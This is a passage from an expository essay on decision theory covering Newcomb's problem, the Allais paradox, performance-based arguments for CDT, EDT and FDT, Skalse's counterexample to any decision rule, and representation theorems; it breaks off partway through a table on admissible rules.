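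Intuitions can distort values as well. Suppose a stranger proves he is telling the truth and asks for $5,000 that the agent would otherwise give to a malaria charity. In return, he will roll a trillion-sided die and, if it lands on one particular number, turn the accessible universe into a utopia. Most people would refuse. A theorist can make sense of refusing by putting an upper limit on how valuable any outcome can be. DiGiovanni objects that the values are supposed to be the agent's reasons for choosing, so the agent should set the limit only if she thinks such a utopia would not be a trillion times better than saving a life.

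The argument is weakest where it separates verdicts from reasons. DiGiovanni counts both general claims about what to choose and claims about single cases as verdicts. But "if one act would certainly have better consequences than another, prefer it" is also a general claim about what to choose, so it would be a verdict too. He can answer that it identifies what makes the act better, while "take one box" doesn't. That difference is real but a matter of degree, since "take one box, because the prediction depends on how you decide" also identifies something that makes the act better. A theorist could state many verdicts on cases in that form, which would make them candidates for direct support.

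### Reflective equilibrium and unstated reasons

The main rival to DiGiovanni's approach is reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described the idea in the 1950s, and John Rawls named it. The theorist begins with verdicts on cases and general principles that seem plausible. Where they conflict, she gives up whichever she is less sure of, and she continues until the remaining verdicts and principles fit together and support one another. Any verdict can be revised, but each has some weight of its own.

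DiGiovanni accepts this as a practical way of finding reasons, but he thinks that, as an account of justification, it repeats the mistake, because it still counts the verdict in addition to the reasons for it. A commenter on his post also objected that people who start from different intuitions could each reach a stable position, which would suggest that there is no single truth about rational choice. Given the survey results, this could happen in practice, with a careful one-boxer and a careful two-boxer both finishing the process with consistent beliefs.

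A defender of using cases can reply that judging reasons on their merits doesn't avoid the problem. If disagreement undermines intuitions about cases, it should also undermine intuitions about reasons, and evidentialists and causal theorists disagree about whether news matters to a choice.

Verdicts can also be defended as evidence of reasons that nobody has yet stated. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. Similarly, a strong feeling that one should cooperate with one's twin might be a response to a good but unstated reason. The feeling would then be evidence of a reason, though not a reason itself. DiGiovanni's argument so far allows for this.

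DiGiovanni answers that a person could have grounds to trust such a feeling if she had often learned whether similar feelings were right, or if someone had tested her record. He grants that people get quick feedback on reasons that are easy to state, because they notice an intuition and soon find the reason behind it. But he says he can't think of many examples involving reasons that take years to put into words, and he knows of nobody who has kept a record of how often such feelings turned out to be right. He would change his mind if well-designed studies showed a good record. Until then, he thinks anyone who relies on these feelings has the burden of proof.

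This is a good reason not to rely on a bare intuition after long reflection has failed to explain it. Unlike the nurse, who learns what happens to her patients, someone who judges that it is rational to cooperate never learns whether the judgment was right. Even compiling the record would be hard. People were one-boxing for decades before anyone wrote down FDT. Its supporters could say that the early one-boxers had sensed a reason that theorists found later, while DiGiovanni could say that the theorists invented a reason to fit the answer, and the dates are consistent with both accounts.

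He is less convincing when he exempts intuitions about reasons from the same test. He says it makes no sense to ask how reliable they are, because they express what seems unacceptable and don't predict anything. His example is the principle that equally balanced possibilities should get equal probabilities, but this principle can lead people into contradiction. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and nothing more is known about their size. The chance that a cube has sides under 50 centimetres is one in two if every length is equally likely, but one in eight if every volume is. The principle seems to support both answers. So an intuition about a reason can lead people astray even if it isn't a prediction, and it is fair to ask how often that happens.

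### The Allais paradox

The best-known clash between a verdict and a principle in decision theory comes from a problem without a predictor, which the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed a version of it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Someone will draw one of 100 tickets at random. The agent chooses between gambles 1 and 2, and then, separately, between gambles 3 and 4.

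| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people choose gamble 1, because it makes them rich for certain, and gamble 4, because its chance of winning is only slightly smaller than gamble 3's and the prize is five times as large. No assignment of values to the prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility. Let u(x) be the value of winning *x*. Choosing gamble 1 over gamble 2 requires:

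u($500,000) > 0.01 · u($0) + 0.10 · u($2,500,000) + 0.89 · u($500,000)

Subtracting 0.89 · u($500,000) from both sides gives:

0.11 · u($500,000) > 0.01 · u($0) + 0.10 · u($2,500,000)

Choosing gamble 4 over gamble 3 requires the opposite inequality, so nobody who maximises expected utility can make both choices.

The choices also violate one of Savage's own axioms, the sure-thing principle, under which any result that two acts share in some states of the world should not affect the choice between them. Savage nevertheless chose gambles 1 and 4 when he first saw the problem, in a form that listed only prizes and probabilities. He then set out the tickets as in the table. With tickets 12 to 100, gambles 1 and 2 have the same result, and so do gambles 3 and 4. With tickets 1 to 11, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. So he asked himself whether he would rather have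 $500,000 for certain or ten chances in 11 of $2,500,000 if one of the first 11 tickets was going to come up. He preferred the certain money, switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, and concluded that he had corrected an error. He admitted that his original choices still attracted him.

Savage did roughly what DiGiovanni recommends. His verdict led him to look for the reasons on each side, and he then based his decision on them. But other people have looked at the same reasons and kept the verdict. Allais thought the axiom was wrong. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky explained the axiom to people in a form meant to be compelling, and found that many still violated it.

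Those who keep the verdict can also give a reason. Lara Buchak argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational agent may care about how a gamble's results are spread out, as well as how good each one is. Under her rule, the agent starts with the value of the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose winning nothing is worth 0, $500,000 is worth 1 and $2,500,000 is worth 1.5, and a cautious agent squares the probabilities:

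- gamble 1: 1
- gamble 2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.985
- gamble 3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- gamble 4: 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.0150

She chooses gambles 1 and 4. With the same values, maximising expected utility would lead her to choose gambles 2 and 4.

Savage's table compares the gambles ticket by ticket, but the certainty of $500,000 belongs to gamble 1 as a whole, so it doesn't appear in any one column. Setting out a problem more clearly can therefore reveal one side's reason but hide the other's. Savage and Buchak both give reasons that one can examine without appealing to the verdict, so DiGiovanni's method doesn't favour Savage over Buchak. It does count against someone who keeps gambles 1 and 4, rejects the axiom, and can say only that the choices feel right.

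### The same answers for different reasons

As an example of how to argue for one-boxing without relying on intuition, DiGiovanni gives a 2012 paper by Wolfgang Spohn. Spohn, a causal theorist, suggests that an agent standing in front of the boxes was committed all along, simply by being rational, and is now discovering her commitment rather than making up her mind. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without having considered the question. If her decision was already in place when the predictor studied her, it helped to cause the prediction. CDT then recommends one-boxing, because the expected values are the same as before, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

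Spohn concedes that being committed without ever having thought about the matter "sounds strange". Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and come to a different conclusion. Spohn could answer that an accurate predictor must have detected something settled beforehand, but that might only have been a trait that would later lead the agent to decide as she did. For his argument to work, the decision itself must precede the prediction, because CDT evaluates the effects of decisions, not of the traits behind them.

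If Spohn is right, supporters of CDT, EDT and FDT can all take one box, and can even agree on the expected values, while disagreeing about why. The smoking lesion still separates his view from EDT, because deciding to smoke doesn't cause the lesion, however early the agent decides. Other explanations are harder to tell apart. In a world without Newcomb-like problems, EDT and CDT would permit the same acts in every decision anyone faced. A student deciding whether to study would do equally well with either theory. But under CDT she should study because it will help her pass, and under EDT because it would be good news about her result. Most people would think CDT's explanation is better, but no decision in that world could show that they were right.

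Some explanations would agree on every possible problem. One person thinks she must keep her promises whenever she can, because she owes it to the people she made them to. Another ranks every outcome in which she breaks a promise below every one in which she doesn't, and always picks the best available outcome. The two would always act alike, so if a decision rule is just a function from problems to permitted acts, they follow the same rule. Even unlimited correct verdicts would support both explanations equally.

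Whether the difference matters depends on what a decision theory is for. It could be a *standard of right choice*, which specifies what makes an act rational, or a *procedure for choosing*, which an agent uses to reach a decision. A doctor in an emergency may follow a checklist that never mentions the patient's chances of survival, although improving those chances is what makes the treatment right. If two checklists always lead to the same treatment, she should use the quicker one, whatever the reasoning behind it, but neither checklist explains why the treatment is right.

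A standard is meant to explain what makes acts rational, so two theories that agree on every act can still be rivals. The reasons behind a procedure matter less directly. People usually rely on them to know that two procedures will always agree, since nobody can try both on every problem, and to predict what will happen when conditions change. Apart from these uses, someone who only wanted a good procedure could ignore the dispute about reasons, provided she could tell which procedures work well without first settling which acts are rational. DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton deny that she could tell this in their essay *Winning isn't enough*.

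## Judging rules by how well their followers do

Since theorists can't agree on the verdicts, some propose judging rules by results. People make decisions to get what they value, and in most of the puzzles that is money, which anyone can count. A performance measure scores a rule by how well its followers do, so using it doesn't require deciding whether any of their choices was correct. A measure that both sides accepted could end disputes that intuitions about cases haven't settled in decades.

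### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In the best-known argument from results, people who take one box in Newcomb's problem taunt those who take both by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and two-boxers with $11,000. Everyone can work this out beforehand.

Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. It wasn't there when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people who were going to choose irrationally. James Joyce, another causal theorist, gave much the same reply in 1999. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe also gives this reply, telling a richer one-boxer, Erica, that the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, similarly separates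 doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions.

Erica, who follows EDT, also sometimes denies that the richer person chose better. In an earlier round, both boxes were transparent. Erica found the larger one empty and took the $1,000. Fred found a million in his and took only that. He went home much richer than Erica, but she thinks he was foolish to leave $1,000 behind. She says the comparison is unfair because Fred could see a million and she couldn't, so they faced different choices. Both women therefore want to compare people in the same circumstances, but they disagree about whether those circumstances include the contents of an opaque box.

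Lewis asked whether both sides could agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He imagined a predictor who leaves the million only for people about to make whichever choice EDT calls irrational. If that choice were two-boxing, then two-boxing would be evidence of getting the million, and EDT would recommend it. The same would happen with one-boxing. If EDT ranked the two choices equally, the predictor would never leave the million, and two-boxing would be ahead by $1,000. Every case therefore leads to a contradiction. A causal theorist can know, as she chooses, that the irrational choice goes with riches, but an evidentialist never can. Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff, in which each side can consistently keep its view of what the riches show.

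### Greene's experiments

Greene tries to make progress by treating decision theory as an experimental science. A pharmacologist testing a drug gives it to some patients and not others, keeps everything else the same, and counts the recoveries. Greene wants theorists to test decisions the same way, using thought experiments, and to look for underlying principles only after seeing the results. He takes this attitude from the economist Thomas Schelling. In one of Schelling's games, two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, and players who picked at random would match half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling held that the best rule for such a game is a rational one, whatever the reasoning behind it.

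One obstacle is that a decision problem describes what an agent believes, and nobody can read payoffs off beliefs. Nozick's original story says only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor. If her confidence is misplaced, one-boxers may not be rich at all. Greene's procedure deals with this in three steps:

1. Describe everything in the agent's beliefs that bears on the choice, including her probabilities and her view of what causes what.
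2. Construct a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that if she is 99% sure of the predictor, the predictor is right 99% of the time.
3. Work out the average payoffs in that situation for different acts, or for people who follow different rules.

He also assumes that the agents can calculate without limit and that the problem is fair. A problem in which a demon kills everyone who follows CDT is unfair, so their deaths are not evidence against CDT.

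Greene says that theorists already take the second step without noticing whenever they state that one-boxers tend to be richer. They disagree about the third step, because the result depends on what the experimenter varies and what she holds fixed.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act doesn't cause | Two-boxing wins | Two-boxing wins |
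| The act | Everything the act is no evidence about | One-boxing wins | Two-boxing wins |
| The decision rule | Everything the rule doesn't cause | One-boxing wins | One-boxing wins |

In the top row, the experimenter keeps the prediction fixed and changes only what the agent does, so taking both boxes always brings an extra $1,000. In the middle row, she lets the prediction vary with the act, as it does among real players, and one-boxers end up with more money. In the bottom row, she gives people different rules before the predictor examines them. The predictor notices the difference, and people whose rule recommends one-boxing usually find $1 million.

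An evidentialist who relies on the taunt has to stop at the middle row, and Greene thinks this is why her riches don't vindicate her theory. MacDermott and colleagues observe that in the transparent version, her choice gives her no new information about the box. Under EDT she therefore takes both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and she averages $11,000. People whose rule is to take only the full box average $990,010, and they can use her own taunt against her. She can answer as Erica answered Fred, but she rejected nearly the same answer when a two-boxer gave it in the ordinary problem.

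Greene varies the rule because weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, and he thinks it would be odd if rationality did too. In his view, if those other differences are removed, the people who do best are the most rational. His method also handles the smoking lesion problem without relying on anyone's intuitions. No rule that a person adopts can change whether she has the lesion, so a rule that forbids smoking deprives her of the pleasure without preventing cancer.

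Which rule an agent follows can matter even in a problem where every act looks equally bad. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will travel to and is waiting for her there. In Ahmed's version, she can pay $1 to let a coin that Death can't predict decide for her. Half of those who pay survive and almost everyone else dies, so agents whose rule recommends paying do far better. But if the coin sends her to Damascus, her journey seems to have the same effects as if she had chosen to go there without the coin, except that she is a dollar poorer.

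A causal theorist can accept all the figures in the bottom row and deny that they bear on the agent's choice. Someone facing the boxes can choose an act, but she can no longer choose the rule that the predictor examined. Greene's own method makes this reply hard to dismiss. His experiment starts when the agent could first adopt a rule, and if the predictor finished before she was born, no rule of hers could have influenced the prediction. Greene says that anyone who credits one-boxers with the million in that case is studying whatever produced the agents, not how rationally they decide. So the argument for one-boxing depends on when the predictor acted, much as it did for resolute choosers.

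### Choosing a measure

Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote most of the DTBench questions, raises the general objection that there is no agreed way to tell, even in a single problem, whether one decision theory does better than another. He suspects that settling on a measure is about as hard as settling on a theory, and that anyone who has settled on one can fairly easily settle on the other. Greene's experiments fit this well, since the top row of the table gives CDT's answers and the middle row gives EDT's.

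Gallow's dialogue shows how two people can agree on every figure and still disagree about who did better. Erica and Chloe each imagine playing Newcomb's problem many times. The million will be there in 99% of a one-boxer's games and 1% of a two-boxer's. (Gallow's own predictor is right 90% of the time.) The average winnings are:

| | In a one-boxer's games | In a two-boxer's games |
|---|---|---|
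| Taking one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Taking both | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Erica's measure scores each choice by the games of the people who make it, so she compares $990,000 with $11,000, and one-boxing wins by $979,000. Chloe's measure compares the choices when both have the same opportunities, so she compares figures within a column, and two-boxing wins by $1,000 in either column. More games wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they would only make both women surer of the four figures.

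Someone could still argue for one measure on its merits, but the argument is likely to end up relying on verdicts about cases. Erica tests Chloe's measure on another game, in which a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors, black or white, he expects the player not to choose. A player who always takes black wins $20 on average, but she would have averaged $80 in those same games by taking white. Black is therefore irrational by Chloe's measure, and so is white, by the same argument. Chloe feels sure that some choice must be rational, so she revises the measure. She has then relied partly on her intuition about a case to choose the standard that was supposed to replace such intuitions.

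Performance measures are still of some use despite the objection, because they agree on ordinary problems. A student whose rule tells her not to study for her exam does worse on every measure, so results can rule out the lookup table. Results can't decide between CDT, EDT and FDT in the same way, because those rules disagree only in Newcomb-like problems, where the measures disagree too.

An evidentialist might admit that her measure is partisan and go on using it. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, gives her a reason not to. In his game a fair coin lands where only the agent can see it. She announces "up" or "down", and a demon who has already predicted her plan guesses how the coin fell. Her payoffs are:

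| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads she obviously says "up". On tails, EDT recommends "down". The demon will have foreseen this and will know that "down" means tails, so she gets 44. If she says "up" on tails instead, the demon will almost certainly have foreseen that and will learn nothing from her announcement. It will then guess at random, and she will average only 34. But following EDT always reveals the coin, so she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. A causal theory that Gallow has defended recommends "up" on tails as well. The demon then has to guess every time, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

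Weatherson doesn't conclude that EDT is false. If the payoff of 400 were less than 60, EDT's followers would be richer again, even though that payoff has no bearing on what to do on tails, the only point where the two theories differ. The result also doesn't favour causal theories in general, since some of them agree with EDT here. He thinks the taunt proves too much, because for almost any two theories, someone can find cases where either one's followers do better on average than the other's.

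Wells had already described a game in which EDT does worse than every version of CDT, because its followers pay to stop themselves from later making a choice they now regard as bad. Ahmed answered that the players aren't in equivalent situations, since each knows which theory she will be using later. Weatherson replies that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer expects an empty box and a one-boxer expects a full one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original taunt is also unfair. *Extracting money from causal decision theorists* presents a case against CDT, a single choice in which its followers voluntarily lose money on average.

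### Comparing FDT with its rivals

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT largely by showing that its followers get higher payoffs. A critic on Less Wrong objects that FDT can't be compared directly with CDT and EDT, because it identifies the agent with her algorithm, while CDT and EDT, as theorists usually present them, treat her as a particular physical being. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the physical being has to decide what to do about someone in another room, while the algorithm decides for both rooms. On the critic's view, these are different decision problems, so a higher payoff in one is no evidence of how to choose in the other.

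The critic makes the point with an invented "genetic decision theory", which identifies an agent with her genes. Identical twins then count as one agent, so they should cooperate, and the theory outperforms CDT by its own standard. Nobody would take that as evidence that people are their genes. The comparison between FDT and EDT has a similar flaw. An evidentialist who thought of herself as an algorithm could reason that if she smokes because she is following her theory, the link between smoking and cancer among other people no longer applies to her. She would then smoke, and FDT would lose its advantage over EDT in the smoking lesion problem.

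Commenters on the post replied that the genetic theory does badly by any standard, since someone who relies on it will cooperate with a twin who has the same genes but a different way of deciding, and the twin will defect. That is a good reason to reject the theory, but the loss comes from a false prediction about the twin, which one could criticise without counting money. CDT and FDT can make exactly the same prediction about the other player and still recommend different acts, so we can't choose between them by the accuracy of their predictions. The critic would settle what an agent is before comparing rules.

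### When past success is a guide

In a 2024 essay, Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni extend these doubts to the idea of choosing standards of rationality by asking which ones win. They consider several meanings of "winning" and argue that none gives much guidance.

Doing well could mean never choosing a course of action that is certain to turn out worse than another. Even someone who accepts this requirement can decide in many incompatible ways. The theorems behind it show that an agent who avoids sure losses behaves as if she were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. They don't establish which probabilities she should have, or even that she must calculate with any.

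"Winning" could mean doing well in the long run by trying various methods and keeping the best. Proofs that this works assume that the agent sees how well each method did and can always try again. But some mistakes are permanent, and people will never observe some of the outcomes they care about most, such as effects on the distant future. If "winning" instead means recommending the acts that already seem right, then judging a rule by whether its followers win is again judging it by its verdicts on cases.

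The remaining possibility is that a method wins if it has worked well so far. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that past success supports future trust only if there is reason to think that whatever made the method work is still operating. For example, what psychologists know about intuition makes it unsurprising that following one's gut may work well for judging people's characters but poorly for picking shares. The belief that the mechanism persists also needs support, and if the only support were the past success of one's beliefs about mechanisms, the same question would arise again. They argue that one eventually has to rely on a principle accepted for its own sake, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. The problem Goodman raised about emeralds with "grue" also arises here, because "this method works" and "this method works until tomorrow" fit the same record.

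Clifton and DiGiovanni ask only for some grounds, however rough, to expect the same causes to be at work. Requiring a detailed theory might be too demanding, since people often do well with methods they don't understand. Sailors prevented scurvy with lemon juice long before anyone had heard of vitamin C. But their later history supports asking for some grounds. In the nineteenth century the British navy replaced lemons with limes, which contain much less of the vitamin, and scurvy came back on some voyages. People didn't understand why.

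A decision rule that has served its followers well in some problems may not do so in others. Suppose a woman has grown rich by one-boxing against predictors who scan each player's brain, and she now meets one who looks up only her profession. Her habit of one-boxing used to help fill the box, but it no longer does. Whether she should still expect to profit from it depends on how the new predictor works, which she can't learn from her past winnings.

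### Personal decision theory

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, June 2026) makes the most explicit attempt so far at an objective measure. Sjölander complains that theorists keep calling one rule better than another without defining "better". He imagines an official who could get a whole population to follow a rule, by education or regulation, and asks which rule would make people best off on average. His measure is E(U(d)), where U(d) is the value a person would get if the official made her follow rule *d*, and E is the average over the population. Like the bottom row of Greene's table, this measure varies the rule and counts all the effects.

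He also proposes a new rule, personal decision theory (PDT). He interprets CDT as recommending the act with the best average effect in the population. PDT recommends the act that would be best for the particular person choosing:

choose the act *a* that maximises E(U(a, ε) | ε; m)

Here ε stands for everything that makes her different from other people, and *m* is her own model of her situation. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% not smoking, and a person scores 1 for the act that suits her and 0 for the other. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average score is 0.6. If everyone follows PDT, each person does what suits her and the average score is 1.

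Sjölander proves that no rule scores higher than PDT on his measure, given two assumptions:

- **Correct models.** Whichever rule people follow, the beliefs they need in order to apply it are true. For PDT, this means that each person knows exactly what she would get from each act.
- **No direct effect.** A rule affects how well people do only through the acts it leads them to choose.

The proof starts from the second assumption, which implies that a person's result depends only on her act. The first assumption implies that a follower of PDT knows which act has the best result and chooses it. Nobody following another rule can do better, so the average result under another rule can't be higher either.

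The theorem depends mostly on the first assumption. Decision theory is mainly about choosing under uncertainty, and a person who knows what every act would bring her faces none. The comparison with CDT is also uneven, because the theorem assumes that followers of PDT know facts about themselves while followers of CDT know only averages. In the smoking example, that difference in knowledge accounts for the whole gap between 0.6 and 1. Most causal theorists would let an agent use whatever she knows about herself, and Sjölander suspects that some of them have meant something like PDT all along.

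The second assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor may respond to the rule itself. Let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one. The score of a rule is then:

E(U(d)) = x · P(taking both under d) + z · (1 − P(predicted to take both under d))

CDT and PDT recommend taking both boxes, and EDT recommends taking only one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be how much following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Compared with a follower of EDT, a follower of CDT gains *x* and loses *z* · Δ on average, so CDT does better than EDT if and only if Δ is less than *x*/*z*, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats followers of PDT and CDT alike, so PDT gets the same score as CDT.

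If the predictor can detect people's rules and is right 99% of the time, Δ is 0.98, and EDT beats PDT by $990,000 to $11,000. If the predictor goes only by age, sex and education, which a new rule doesn't alter, Δ is zero. If it then expects half the population to take both boxes, PDT wins by $501,000 to $500,000. This result is useful because it shows exactly how the ranking depends on the value of Δ, which the usual story leaves out.

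It doesn't answer Oesterheld, though. Sjölander says that the right measure depends on one's perspective, and he adopts the official's. An official who expects brain-scanning predictors has good reason to teach EDT, and a causal theorist can agree while still holding that the pupils will choose irrationally when they reach the boxes. The measure also counts effects that have nothing to do with choosing well. In Sjölander's own example, following CDT might make people so introspective that they become unhappy, which would lower CDT's score even if all their acts were the best available. Such effects matter to someone deciding which rule to teach, but they aren't evidence about which acts are rational.

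## What can be proved about whole classes of problems

Unlike any set of test cases, a theorem like Sjölander's applies to every problem that meets its assumptions, including problems nobody has thought of yet. Some theorists have therefore looked for a proof that one rule does at least as well as competing rules on all problems, or on all problems in some well-defined class.

No decision rule can outperform all others in every setting, as Yudkowsky and Soares accept. They return to the rule that picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and imagine a reliable predictor who rewards people for following it and punishes everyone else. The alphabetical rule beats CDT, EDT and FDT there, but that is no reason to choose alphabetically anywhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares hope instead for a rule that matches or beats every rival in fair problems, which reward agents for what they do or would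 do, not for which rule they use to decide.

### A problem built against any rule

In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) argues that even this may be unattainable. In the counterexample to a rule X, an agent may take only one of two boxes. One is open and holds $1,000, and the other is closed. Whoever set up the game put $2,000 in the closed box if X forbids taking it, and left it empty if X permits taking it. The agent knows all this.

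Skalse assumes that a satisfactory rule always permits at least one act, which leaves three possibilities:

| X permits | Closed box | X's followers get | A rival rule could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the open box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the closed box | empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | empty | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the third row, someone who follows X and takes the open box with probability *p* averages $1,000 × *p*. A rival rule that always takes the open box does at least as well, and following X doesn't guarantee doing as well as the rival. So whatever X recommends, some other rule does better here. The no-free-lunch theorems average over every possible pattern of verdicts, but this argument needs only one problem for each rule.

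Adding an exception to X for this problem doesn't help, because the amended rule is a new rule with its own version of the problem. If X's advice depends on the agent's probabilities, the person filling the box can take those into account too.

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) proves a related result with more boxes. Dan must take one of *n* boxes, and Emma assigns a probability to each choice. (They could be two parts of one agent.) A predictor who knows Emma's probabilities puts the prize in the first box to which she gives a probability of at most 1/*n*. There must be such a box, since her probabilities add up to 1. So Emma must think Dan has at least a 1 − 1/*n* chance of missing the prize, which is 90% with ten boxes.

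### Whether the problem is fair

A theorist who wants to exclude Skalse's problem as unfair to X needs a principle for doing so, and the existing accounts of fairness don't clearly supply one.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. This excludes the alphabetical predictor and a mind reader who pays people for what they would do in some other problem. Greene requires that the conditions for reward make no essential reference to the theory the agent uses. He thinks ignoring this condition would be like calling a flu treatment ineffective because someone had poisoned all the patients who received it.

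Skalse's problem seems to pass both tests. Anyone who takes the closed box gets whatever is in it, and its contents are the same for everyone. The person who fills it needs to know what X recommends, but not whether the agent follows X. The description mentions a theory, but not as the one the agent uses. A ban on mentioning any decision procedure would exclude the problem, but would probably also exclude the twin prisoner's dilemma, because that problem depends on the two prisoners reasoning alike.

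Both Greene, and Yudkowsky and Soares, also require the agent's beliefs to be accurate, and for some rules this condition is more useful. Suppose X is CDT, and the agent thinks the closed box is full with probability *q*. Taking it is worth $2,000 × *q* to her. If *q* is at least 0.5, CDT permits taking the box, and the box is empty. If *q* is below 0.5, CDT forbids taking it, and the box is full. Either way, she assigns the truth a probability of at most 0.5. A follower of CDT can't face this problem with accurate beliefs, so a causal theorist could set the problem aside.

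FDT can't be defended that way. An agent following FDT reasons that if her decision function returned "closed", the closed box would be empty and she would get nothing, whereas if it returned "open", she would get $1,000. FDT therefore permits only the open box, and the closed one holds $2,000. She can know all this and still leave with $1,000, while a CDT follower facing the same boxes works out what FDT recommends and takes the $2,000.

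Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this kind of trouble in a footnote. They imagine an FDT agent called Fiona and someone who keeps a copy of her and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while agents following CDT or EDT might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think Fiona's result in the game "act differently from Fiona" should be compared with the CDT agent's result in the game "act differently from the CDT agent". In Skalse's problem, that comparison only requires swapping the name of the rule. FDT gets $1,000 in its own version, and CDT gets $1,000 or nothing in its own, depending on *q*, so FDT does at least as well. But Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another. They also say they don't yet know whether FDT is optimal or how to define optimality formally.

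### When two agents face the same problem

Skalse considers another reply, which is that followers of X and followers of a rival rule aren't facing the same problem even when they look at the same boxes. He distinguishes three ways in which two situations can be equivalent:

- **Physically:** they have the same states and acts, and the acts have the same consequences with the same values.
- **Experientially:** the agents make the same observations before choosing.
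- **Epistemically:** the agents give every proposition the same probability.

A follower of X and a follower of the rival rule are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if each knows her own rule, they have different expectations about their actions and the results, so their situations aren't epistemically equivalent. A theorist who requires epistemic equivalence can say that the higher payoff came from a different problem.

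But as Weatherson pointed out to Ahmed, this requirement would also rule out comparisons in Newcomb's problem between players who know which theory they follow.

One could also say that X's recommendation was correct even though its followers got less. If X recommends the open box, they get $1,000, and if it had recommended the closed box, they would have got nothing. But someone who follows the rival rule and takes the $2,000 surely hasn't made a mistake either. The right act would then depend on which theory the agent already follows, which is strange for a standard of rational choice. Skalse suspects that this makes sense only if the two agents face different problems after all.

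Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment. He avoids the difficulty by holding that the rational act is the one recommended by whichever theory does best in the situation under study. This is consistent, but it gives up on a single rule that theorists could trust in all decision problems.

Game theorists accept a similar limit. *How can we compare decision theories?*, an early forum discussion, gives the example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A strategy must defect in every round to do as well as possible against an opponent who always defects, but defecting in the first round lowers its total score against an opponent who cooperates only until the other player defects. So no strategy is best against both, but people still study which strategies do well against which opponents.

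### Representation theorems

The older mathematical case for expected utility doesn't compare payoffs. It starts from conditions on an agent's preferences, called axioms, and proves that anyone who meets them can be described as maximising expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind, for gambles whose probabilities the agent already knows. They used four axioms:

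- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, some chance of A with C as the alternative is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B when the alternative to each is the same third gamble.

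If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a way of assigning a value u(o) to each outcome such that she prefers A to B exactly when

Σ P(o | A) · u(o) > Σ P(o | B) · u(o)

The values are unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales. Savage's 1954 theorem starts from preferences among acts, without assuming any probabilities, and derives both the probabilities and the values.

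These results cover infinitely many choices, which a finite set of test cases can't do. But they concern the pattern of a person's preferences, not how she arrives at them. A lookup table filled in by someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms would also satisfy them. It would choose *as if* it were maximising expected utility, without calculating anything.

We also can't use representation theorems to choose between the rules in this dispute. Ethan Bolker proved one that suits EDT, and James Joyce proved one for CDT in 1999, which Yudkowsky and Soares borrow for FDT. Each theorem shows that its rule fits some coherent set of preferences, but all three rules can meet that condition and still give conflicting advice about Newcomb's problem.

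### Complete class theorems

The statistician Abraham Wald took a different approach in the 1940s, and *Complete Class* argues that it gives expected utility a better foundation. Some popular arguments for using probabilities show that an agent without them would accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money. *Complete Class* objects that these arguments depend on imaginary swindles rather than the decisions the agent actually faces. Wald's approach identifies a better option for the agent in the decision she is facing.

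A rule is *admissible* if no other available rule does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one. Suppose there are two states and three acts with these values:

| Act | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 1 |
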